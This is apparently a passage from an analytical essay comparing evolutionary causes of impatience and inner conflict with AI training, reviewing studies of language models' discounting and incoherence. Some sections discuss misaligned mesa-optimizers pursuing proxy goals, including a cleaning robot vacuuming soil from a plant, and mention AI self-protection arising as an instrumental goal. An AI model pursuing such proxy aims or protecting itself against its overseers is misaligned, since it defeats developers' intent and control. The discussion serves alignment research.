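If the mouse results hold up, they also count against the historical explanation. Changing one gene was enough to make a mouse more or less willing to wait, and selection can act on small changes like that.

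### One compromise or two agents?

Spurrett accepts that genes within one individual can have conflicting interests but denies that this makes the individual inconsistent. Suppose the genes a baby inherits from its father gain if it cries more, and those from its mother gain if it cries less. The baby will still have some definite tendency to cry, which may differ from what would be best for the genome as a whole but needn't change from one night to the next.

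The same applies to discounting. If a discount rate of 2 percent a year suited someone's maternal genes and 6 percent suited her paternal genes, she might end up with 4 percent, or one side might win outright. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* describes the principle that "the loudest voice prevails", in which one copy of a gene is silenced and the other is expressed at the level that suits it. Either way, she would have one constant rate and never reverse her preferences. Reversals would follow only if the two sets of genes shaped separate parts of the brain with different discount rates.

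Spurrett thinks it unlikely that genes build separate inner agents to represent them. He finds it more plausible that they exploit an existing division of labor, for example by strengthening a brain region whose function benefits them. Experiments with mouse embryos provide tentative evidence for this. When researchers mixed normal cells with cells whose genes all came from fathers, the added cells were well represented in the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger, but not in the cortex. Cells whose genes all came from mothers showed the reverse pattern and also contributed to the striatum.

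Interpreting this as a paternal appetite and a maternal planner is speculative. Haig himself wrote that too little was known for anything except "wild speculations". That interpretation would also put the striatum on the planner's side, even though it is one of the regions that are active when people choose impatiently.

### How to tell history from genetic conflict

If inner conflict comes from inherited brain structure, species with similar circuits should show similar conflicts. The conflict should not depend on which parent a gene came from or whether a choice affects relatives. For example, someone alone deciding whether to eat a cake would be as divided as someone deciding whether to share it.

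In *Kinship asymmetries and the divided self*, Haig expects imprinted genes to affect dealings among relatives. If a choice affects only the chooser's own reproduction, her maternal and paternal genes gain or lose equally, because each is equally likely to pass to her children. The conflict should therefore be strongest over half-siblings and other relatives on one side of the family. It should fade in species where pairs mate for life, since full siblings are equally related through both parents. *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* suggests studying prairie voles, which vary in how monogamous they are, to see whether imprinting responds to such differences. By contrast, the theory based on variation among males predicts disagreement even over a gamble that affects nobody else.

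Breeding experiments can separate the explanations more directly. Researchers can disable an imprinted gene and compare mice that inherit the disabled copy from their fathers with mice that inherit it from their mothers. Genetic conflict predicts that the two groups will behave differently, while brain history gives no reason to expect a difference. To study changes of mind, researchers would also have to vary how far in advance of the rewards the mice choose. In Dent and colleagues' task the smaller reward was always 1 second away, so the results show how willing the mice were to wait, but not whether either gene makes them abandon a plan.

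## Which of these causes exist in the training of AI systems?

Gradient-based training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, in small steps that improve a measured score. Like natural selection, it keeps whatever works, whether or not anyone understands why. But networks don't die or reproduce, so explanations based on births and deaths can't apply directly. For each cause, we need to know which feature of animal life it depends on and whether training has that feature too.

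### The discount factor in place of a death rate

The nearest counterpart to mortality and population growth is the discount factor in reinforcement learning, the method that Dulberg and colleagues used to train their agents. Many reinforcement learning programs multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. This is exponential discounting with γ in place of δ. A reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7 percent of its weight if γ is 0.99 and 61 percent if γ is 0.999. Engineers often describe γ by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999.

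Tannira and Bettencourt's general rule for when to stop waiting uses −ln γ, where γ is the discount factor, in place of the population growth plus mortality used in biology. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) makes the link to mortality explicit. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values its options exactly as if it didn't discount but had a 1 percent chance of dying at each step.

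A developer chooses the discount factor γ, whereas an animal's death rate comes from its surroundings. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which an agent can take 10 units of reward at once or 200 units four steps later. The later reward is worth 200γ⁴, so the agent takes the 10 units if γ is below about 0.47 and waits if it is higher.

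They also trained agents on small grids and measured the agents' total undiscounted reward. Agents that had to gather 40 scattered items did best with horizons of 16 or 32 steps. Agents that had to reach a goal while avoiding lava did best with horizons between 32 and 512 steps, and worse with no discounting. Some short-sightedness can therefore help an agent learn even when nobody wants it to be impatient. One likely reason is that a distant reward depends on many later events, which makes it harder to estimate. This is closer to the argument about timing, that animals time short delays more accurately than long ones, than to any argument about mortality.

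Like any exponential discounter, an agent with a constant discount factor may be short-sighted but isn't inconsistent.

### Do language models discount?

Language models may not discount future rewards at all. In the first stage of training, they learn to predict the next token of existing text, usually a word or part of a word. The usual score gives each prediction the same weight, so there is no discount factor. Developers often add a stage of reinforcement learning, where they can discount future rewards or avoid discounting by setting the discount factor, γ, to 1.

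Developers have a reason not to discount rewards when they train models to write long answers. Suppose a model writes 2,000 words and gets a single score at the end. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per word, that score would count for about two billionths of its value at the first word, so training could hardly improve how the answer begins. Even with γ = 0.999, the model would learn to answer too briefly. A correct answer would be worth 0.37 after 1,000 words and 0.90 after 100, so a 100-word answer with a 45 percent chance of being right would have a higher expected value than a 1,000-word answer that was certain to be right.

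Developers of leading models rarely publish the discount setting they use in training, so we can't assume that a given model was or wasn't trained to discount later rewards. A context window is the amount of earlier text a model can take into account. Its size doesn't determine how much weight training gives to later rewards, although Tannira and Bettencourt write that a larger window improves AI performance by reducing discounting.

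### Does shared risk matter in training?

Disasters that hit a whole population at once slow its growth because growth compounds from year to year. Training usually averages scores instead. If each attempt at a task is equally likely to score 1.5 or 0.6, the expected score is 1.05 whether the attempts succeed and fail independently or all together. If they all go badly at once, the next adjustment may be poor, but averaging adds no lasting penalty for shared risk.

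A developer could introduce such a penalty by using a score that compounds. For example, a trading program scored on the logarithm of its final wealth would learn to avoid losses that hit all its investments at once. Without something like this, the explanation from shared disasters has no counterpart in training.

### Attempts that end without warning

Fedus and colleagues adapted Sozou's argument about uncertain hazards to learning agents. At the start of each episode (one attempt at a task), their environment draws a hazard rate that is hidden from the agent and stays constant until the episode ends. If the hazard rates follow Sozou's exponential distribution with mean k, an agent whose only goal is to maximize reward should value its options as if it discounted them by 1/(1 + kt).

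Standard learning methods rely on a constant discount factor, so Fedus and colleagues trained one network to estimate values under many discount factors at once. They then combined the estimates, using the fact that

∫ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt), with γ running from 0 to 1

In practice they used a weighted sum over a limited number of discount factors.

They tested the method in Pathworld, where an agent chooses one of several paths and follows it until it reaches a reward or dies. Path number i has i² steps and a reward of i at the end. With k = 0.05, the formulas give these values for three of the paths:

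| Path | Steps | Average reward, given the hazards | Value with a single γ of 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.80 |

An agent with a single discount factor of 0.975 correctly prefers path 4. But if it could choose only between paths 1 and 10, it would take path 1, although path 10 yields nearly twice as much on average. The hyperbolic agent's estimates were much more accurate when its assumptions about the hazards were right. When the hazards followed a uniform distribution instead, its average squared error was 0.235, only slightly lower than the 0.266 of the single-discount agent.

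Fedus and colleagues also tried the hyperbolic agent on 19 Atari video games, where it outscored a strong standard agent on 14. But a version that learned values for many discount factors and acted on only one did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning the extra values, and choosing hyperbolically seems to have added little. This makes sense, because the games are stable and repetitive, with few of the hidden hazards that would make hyperbolic discounting useful.

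Pathworld agents choose only once, so the experiment can't show whether they would reverse their preferences. An agent that applied the same hyperbolic formula again at a later choice would ignore the evidence from its survival so far, and it could reverse its preference for the same reason as an animal that forgets 30 safe days.

Ordinary training in such an environment needn't produce this mistake. In the earlier example with two kinds of bushes, almost all the bushes that still have fruit after 30 days are safe. A network that can tell it has waited 30 days gets feedback on that situation mainly from safe bushes, so it can learn to keep waiting. It would tend to reverse its preference only if both it couldn't distinguish a bush it had watched for 30 days from a new one and new bushes were much more common in training.

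Samiei and colleagues let the weights on different discount factors vary with the agent's situation, and trained them on undiscounted rewards. Their agent adapted well when the task changed, but in about half of the runs on the third task it gave most weight to discount factors that had done worse on their own. A design like this gives an agent patient and impatient parts whose influence can shift, which could cause preference reversals, but training on undiscounted rewards also gives the agent a way to correct them.

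### Rules that training leaves tied

The short-term foraging rule has a more direct counterpart in AI training. If a network trained only on patch-foraging tasks, this rule and one that maximized the long-term rate would earn the same score, so the score couldn't determine which one the network learned. The two rules would lead to different choices in a self-control task.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the general problem with the example of a program that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The program may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things. If it later encounters blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might go to either.

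A short-sighted rule can arise in this way only if it does about as well as the better rule on the training tasks and is at least as easy to learn. It then causes mistakes only on tasks where the two rules differ. Developers can prevent these mistakes by training the network on such tasks, if they think of them.

### Wants that save computation

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between what training selects a system to do and what the system itself tries to achieve, if anything. Natural selection has adapted plants to survive, but plants don't search for ways to survive. Similarly, a network may follow learned rules of thumb without pursuing any goal. They call a network a mesa-optimizer if it searches for actions that satisfy an objective of its own. In 2019 they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

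Such a network could acquire delegated wants for much the same reason as an animal. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe might slightly reduce her chance of having children 20 years later. Because stubbing her toe hurts, she can avoid it without making that calculation. Training might similarly give a network simpler aims that usually raise its score, leaving more computation for planning how to achieve them. This requires a fairly stable link between those aims and the score. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to save more computation in complex environments, which also offer more possible aims.

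Problems start when pursuing the learned goal no longer produces the intended result. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot learns the goal of collecting dust in its vacuum cleaner. During training, the easiest way to do this is to clean the floor, but later the robot finds it can vacuum the soil out of a potted plant.

However, one reason for delegated wants is weaker in networks. Early humans could see food and feel pain, but they had no way to learn about DNA, so a brain that aimed at spreading its genes would have needed an inborn model of them. A network's input often contains much more information about what it is scored on, so the network may be able to represent that objective without an inborn model. Evolution also had to specify the brain indirectly, through a genome, while training sets a network's parameters directly.

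### Does limited computation divide a network?

Livnat and Pippenger's argument for conflicting parts depends on the brain's limited capacity. A neural network also has a fixed number of parameters and does a limited amount of computation for each word or action. But brain tissue uses energy throughout an animal's life, while extra parameters don't lower a network's score unless the developer adds a penalty for them. Limited size would therefore favor conflicting parts mainly in a network too small to learn the full solution.

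Limits on time and size can also have opposite effects on whether a network searches for plans. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that penalizing long computations would make search less likely, but would make a network that did search more likely to pursue simple substitutes for the objective. Penalizing the length of the network's description would make search more likely, since a short procedure for finding good actions can replace a long list of them.

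Bisin and Iantchev's argument applies less well to AI training because neural networks don't inherit harmful mutations. The closest counterpart is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout favors spare capacity, but it doesn't give the parts different goals. The parts of Dulberg and colleagues' divided agent had different goals only because the researchers gave each part its own reward.

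Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory predicts several motives even when there is a single reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, explains how this would work in people. If someone tells a joke and sees a friend smile, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Over time these form a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. Other rewards in other situations would form other shards.

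According to *Shard Theory*, an overview on the AI Alignment Forum, the shards in a large network might be sophisticated enough that we could model them as negotiating with one another. This might also explain akrasia (acting against one's better judgment).

The theory requires that training reward different behavior in different situations and rarely combine those situations. Suppose a network is rewarded for speed in some tasks and for care in others, and then gets a task that seems to call for both. If it has learned two separate tendencies, they may conflict. More training on such tasks would reward whichever balance worked best, so the conflict should be strongest in unfamiliar situations. As in animals, having several motives would cause preference reversals only if the motives' influence shifted as a reward came near.

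### What earlier training leaves behind

Gradient-based training, like natural selection, can get stuck with an old design because each step depends on what improves the score at that point.

Suppose two parameters, a and b, can each range from 0 to 1, and the score is

ab − 0.05(a + b)

Raising either parameter to 1 on its own lowers the score by 0.05, but raising both to 1 adds 0.9. If both start at 0, training leaves them there. If both start at 0.1, raising either one improves the score, so training moves towards the better solution. Networks usually start with random parameters, which may let them get around some obstacles that would hold up a population for millions of generations.

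Hubinger and colleagues also argue that parts of a network that depend on few other parts tend to develop first. Aiming at a simple substitute for the objective may require fewer parts than aiming at the objective itself, because the network doesn't need to learn how the two are related. The network might therefore become good at pursuing the substitute first and pursue the real objective later, if at all. They call the argument informal, and it assumes that the network's computation divides neatly into such parts.

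The stages of a language model's training could preserve old tendencies in a similar way. Reinforcement learning starts from a network that has already learned to predict text, and it puts little pressure on the network to lose an earlier tendency that doesn't lower the reward. But it can change the parameters that support old skills, and networks sometimes lose those skills when they learn something new. An early tendency should therefore survive best if later training is short, rewards it or rarely triggers it.

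Language models could also acquire present bias from the text they are trained on, which has no counterpart in the evolutionary explanations. People wrote most of that text, and predicting what someone will do may require a model to represent that person's impatience and mixed motives. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network could reuse what it learned about human decisions when making its own. A language model might then show present bias because people do, even if nothing in its own training made impatience useful.

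### Nothing corresponds to rival genes

Maternal and paternal genes can conflict because they reach later generations by different routes. A network's parameters have no such separate routes. Training adjusts them all to improve the same score, and copying the network copies them all.

Developers can combine several scores, for example one for helpfulness and one for safety. But if the helpfulness score would raise a parameter by 3 and the safety score would lower it by 1, their sum raises it by 2. The network ends up with one definite tendency, like Spurrett's crying baby.

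Selection could still act on whole AI systems if companies copied the ones that attracted the most customers and dropped the rest. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper co-written by the philosopher Simon Friederich, criticizes Dan Hendrycks's argument about natural selection among AIs. Even if Hendrycks is right, competition between systems doesn't explain conflict inside one.

The paper also mentions an argument that AI systems could come to protect themselves without natural selection, because survival is useful for almost any goal. Self-protection that arose this way wouldn't give a network conflicting motives either.

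### Is evolution a good guide to training?

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example of a process that produced something with goals different from its own, since people want many things besides spreading their genes and may choose not to have children. Strictly speaking, evolution has no goals, and Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" that they don't expect to survive close scrutiny.

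Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on the analogy between natural selection and AI training in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream, and that it will be just as hard to predict from AI systems' training what they will want. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to the book, objects that their arguments aren't rooted in evidence.

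Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a more specific objection. Evolution shapes a genome, which builds a brain, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and nearly all of that learning disappears when the person dies. Training an AI system, by contrast, adjusts the learner directly and keeps the results.

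Pope concludes that ancestral and modern humans are more like two networks with the same design trained on different data than like one network before and after its release. Someone who grows up with contraception learns what to want in a world that contains it, so her choices don't show what a trained network will do when it meets something new.

This is a strong objection to using contraception as evidence about trained networks. But people also inherit some of the signals they learn from, such as hunger and pain, which selection shaped in earlier conditions. In an AI system, the score plays the role of those signals. If people overeat because food tastes too good for modern conditions, the nearest equivalent is a developer rewarding the wrong thing and the network learning exactly what was rewarded.

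Pope instead compares AI training with human learning within a lifetime. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed him, presents this comparison as central to shard theory. Other critics prefer a comparison with animal breeding, because breeders choose the traits they want and can correct mistakes as they go.

Pope also argued that no sensible developer would let an inner learning process run far longer than the outer one without supervision. Developers have since taken a small step toward this by building AI models that reason at length before answering, although this reasoning doesn't normally change the models' parameters.

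A more recent post, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, argues that the analogy may have been reasonable in 2005, but we now have much better evidence from trained AI systems. It also suggests that people aren't more eager to have children because a stronger drive would have had disadvantages. One commenter replied that people have far more children than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, and that whether this counts as a success for evolution is a matter of interpretation.

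In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, one character expects the goals of the first human-level AI to bear no resemblance to the score used to train it. The other answers that developers routinely train networks for specific tasks and get what they trained for. Both can be right about different cases, because a network can do what its developer wanted on familiar tasks and still have learned a rule that fails on unfamiliar ones.

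Evidence from trained systems should count for more than any analogy when it addresses the same question. Where there is no such evidence, the comparison with evolution is more useful for some causes than for others, depending on what each one requires:

| Cause in animals | Nearest counterpart in training | What it could produce, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality and population growth | The discount factor | Short-sighted but consistent choices, if it is below 1 |
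| Shared disasters | None if the score averages results | Caution about shared risk, if the score compounds |
| Uncertain hazards | Episodes that end unpredictably | Diminishing impatience; reversals if the agent ignores how long it has already survived |
| Short-term rules | Rules that do equally well in training | Impatience and reversals in tasks that training left out |
| Delegated wants | Simple aims that usually raise the score | Conflicting aims, if the network pursues several and circumstances set them against each other |
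| Limited brain tissue | Limited parameters or computation | Opposed parts, if the network can't hold a full solution |
| Old brain circuits | Tendencies from earlier training | Leftover habits, if later training doesn't remove them |
| Rival genes | None within a network | No conflict from this source |

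## Are trained AI systems impatient or internally divided?

Researchers have given language models many of the questions psychologists use to study patience in people, such as whether they would choose $1,000 now or a larger sum later. The models aren't actually paid and don't have to wait, so their answers are stated preferences, which may not match what they do in a long task.

### A hyperbola in the answers

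In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 due in 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that the model valued as highly as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000 for a delay of 12 months, the model values money due in a year at half its face value. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbola fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

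Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve from their main analysis, so their result applies only to the more consistent models. They also take hyperbolic discounting to mean that larger models put considerable weight on the future, but a hyperbolic curve can also be steep. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 per day values a reward due in a year at 3 percent of its full amount, while someone who discounts exponentially at 5 percent a year values it at 95 percent. Because one option was always available immediately, the answers can show diminishing impatience but not preference reversals.

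Findings differ on how impatient language models are. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted money more steeply than people do. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that models discounted less steeply, with daily discount rates (k) below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a reward due in 30 days would keep at least 87 percent of its value for the models and about 72 percent for people. The studies used different models and different questions, so we can't tell whether models have become more patient.

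There is less sign of present bias. *Artificial Finance* (2025) estimated β and δ for seven models and compared them with people in 53 countries. The models were mostly at the patient end of both scales. But some of the estimates make little sense as preferences. Four models had a δ above 1, which implies valuing money more the longer it is delayed, and Gemini's median β was 1.13, a bias towards the future.

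### Rewording the question

A model with a real time preference should choose the later reward more often when it is larger and less often when it takes longer to arrive. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices didn't follow this pattern.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models could take account of a deadline. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In the key cases, they set a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, still chose the larger sum about half of the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time. An answer that looks patient may therefore come from failing to account for the deadline.

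Swapping the order of the options doesn't always change a model's preference. Qwen3-4B's stayed the same when there was no deadline. But instructions can also change a model's choices. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that two reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

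Researchers can also change these choices without changing the prompt. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, compared the internal activity of Qwen3-32B on short-term and long-term answers, such as what a project could deliver in 30 days and what position it should reach in ten years. They then used the difference to shift the model's activity towards one kind of answer or the other while it advised a user whether to take money now or later. Normally, the later sum had to be 2.67 times as large, on average, before the model recommended waiting. Shifting its activity towards the long-term answers reduced this to 1.12, and shifting it towards the short-term answers raised it to 8.34. A random change of the same size had a smaller and less consistent effect. The model has an internal pattern that influences its choices about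 time, but we can't tell from this experiment how training produced it.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Some studies give models real choices instead of hypothetical ones. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start work on whichever they chose. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. This difference was larger in more capable models, whose choices also contradicted one another less often. But neither task was delayed, so these choices aren't evidence of impatience.

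*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' answers to standard preference tests with their behavior in three games where their own payoff conflicted with the group's or the environment's. The answers didn't consistently predict behavior in the games. But behavior in one game helped predict behavior in the others, so the models weren't acting at random.

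Their method also allows for two kinds of short-sightedness. An agent may care less about later rounds, or it may fail to plan for them. An agent that gives later rounds no weight makes the same choices as one that plans only one round ahead. A model that neglects the end of a long task could therefore have a planning problem rather than a time preference.

A direct test could adapt Reddinger's experiment on putting off tedious work. A model would divide a fixed number of sorting tasks between the early and late parts of a long session. It would choose once at the start and again when the early work was due, and then have to do the work. If it repeatedly moved work to the later part without having learned anything new, that would be evidence of time inconsistency in its actions as well as its statements.

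### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers spread around their own average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that answers 12, 13 and 14 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 0.7, while one that answers 7, 10 and 13 has no bias and a variance of 6. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by the sum of squared bias and variance, which is 7 percent for the first model and 100 percent for the second.

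The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on tasks that included science questions and programming. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When a model attempted the same question several times, its longer attempts were more incoherent than its shorter ones but about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely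 to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that this definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that the paper confuses it with the ordinary meaning of the word. The example above supports the objection. The second model's error is entirely "incoherent", but its total error is smaller, at 6 compared with 9.7 for the first model. Reducing a model's bias would make it more incoherent by this measure even if it became no more erratic. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make fewer errors overall and still have a higher incoherence score.

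Another post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion. For one thing, confusion could make a model both reason for longer and answer less consistently, so the long reasoning needn't cause the inconsistency. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because a model may get confused on one attempt and not on another.

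The tasks also limit what we can conclude about wrong goals. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives suited these tasks well. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve.

### Why random error isn't inner conflict

Suppose one model has a single aim but sometimes misjudges its options, so it takes a smaller, sooner reward in three runs out of ten, however far away the rewards are. Another model has two stable motives, one to finish quickly and one to work carefully, and the first grows stronger as a deadline approaches. In every run, this second model plans to be careful, then rushes when the deadline is near.

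The first model has high variance but no conflict. The second model is conflicted, but it makes the same choice every time it is in the same situation, so it has no variance. If careful work was the right choice, Hägele and colleagues' method would count the second model's rushing as bias. Taking the majority choice over many runs would correct most of the first model's mistakes but none of the second's.

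High variance doesn't rule out conflict either, since small accidents could decide the outcome when two motives are evenly matched. A commenter on the first critique suggests that coherence can also mean "making internal tradeoffs efficiently". That kind of coherence is closer to what theories of a divided mind are about, but counting random errors doesn't measure it.

Mazeika and colleagues found that, across 500 possible outcomes, the largest models had less than a 1 percent chance of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This is some evidence against motives that settle each choice by majority vote, like those of the animal choosing where to sleep, but not against conflicting motives weighed on one scale.

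To find conflict directly, researchers would have to identify two patterns of internal activity present during the same choice and show that weakening them separately shifts the choice in opposite directions. Each pattern would also have to keep shifting choices toward its own goal in unfamiliar situations. Otherwise, the network may just be comparing the benefits and drawbacks of a single goal. Mráz and Shenk's experiment changed choices along one direction, so it doesn't show that the model contains two opposed parts.

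### Three possible sources of human-like impatience

A language model could give impatient answers because it imitates human text, because its training score rewarded impatience, or because of the test's wording. Comparing a model at successive stages of training could help separate these causes.

A base model has only learned to predict text. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually add supervised fine-tuning, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes as more text prediction, this time on examples of instructions with good responses. This is still imitation, so a model that first becomes impatient at this stage may have copied its impatience from the examples.

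In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They asked Olmo-3-7B, whose training stages are public, 4,442 such questions, each 30 times directly and in 30 everyday scenarios. The table gives the share of questions on which the model strongly favored one answer.

| Training stage | Preference survived rewording | Preference didn't survive |
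|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all later stages | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the lasting preferences were already present in the base model, while later training mainly added preferences that depended on the wording. We can't assume that impatience follows the same pattern, but the same method could test it:

| Source of impatience | When it should appear | Effect of rewording |
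|---|---|---|
| Human text | In the base model or after supervised fine-tuning | Little, if the implied speaker stays the same |
| Training score | During reinforcement learning | Little |
| Wording of the test | At any stage | Large |

A base model continues whatever text it gets, so its answers can depend on who seems to be speaking. It might give patient answers in a savings guide and impatient ones in a gambler's diary, imitating people in both cases. Researchers would therefore need to change the wording without changing the implied speaker.

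Even then, the stages don't completely separate the causes. The score in reinforcement learning often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from Llama and Gemma base models differed in the values they favored, and that further training narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A preference that appears during reinforcement learning could therefore still come from human text.

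A stronger test would train several copies of one base model with scores that differ only in how much they reward early results. If the copies then differed in patience on reworded questions and in long tasks, the scores must have caused the difference. Training can probably change a model's patience, because Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained a model to adopt chosen attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched the targets.

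### Which findings bear on evolution?

Hyperbolic answers from a language model aren't evidence for any evolutionary explanation of impatience. A model that imitated people's writing would reproduce their impatience whether it came from uncertain hazards, short-term foraging rules or a mismatch with modern life. Wang and colleagues' finding about tedium has the same limitation. People often write about disliking tedious work, so imitation could explain such preferences, although Wang and colleagues suggest that training objectives don't easily explain them.

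The random errors in *The Hot Mess of AI* aren't relevant to Livnat and Pippenger's argument either, which is about stable parts with different aims. Buchanan and Foster's result is slightly more relevant because it shows that a training score can directly shape a preference. It doesn't show that our ancestors' living conditions shaped human preferences in the same way.

Agents that learn without human text, like those in Dulberg and colleagues' grid world, can provide better evidence because they have no human impatience to copy. For example, researchers could train agents only on patch tasks and then give them a self-control task. If the agents reversed their preferences as food came near, this would show that a rule learned in patches can produce reversals as a by-product. To show that reversals arose this way in animals, we would still need evidence about the choices their ancestors faced.
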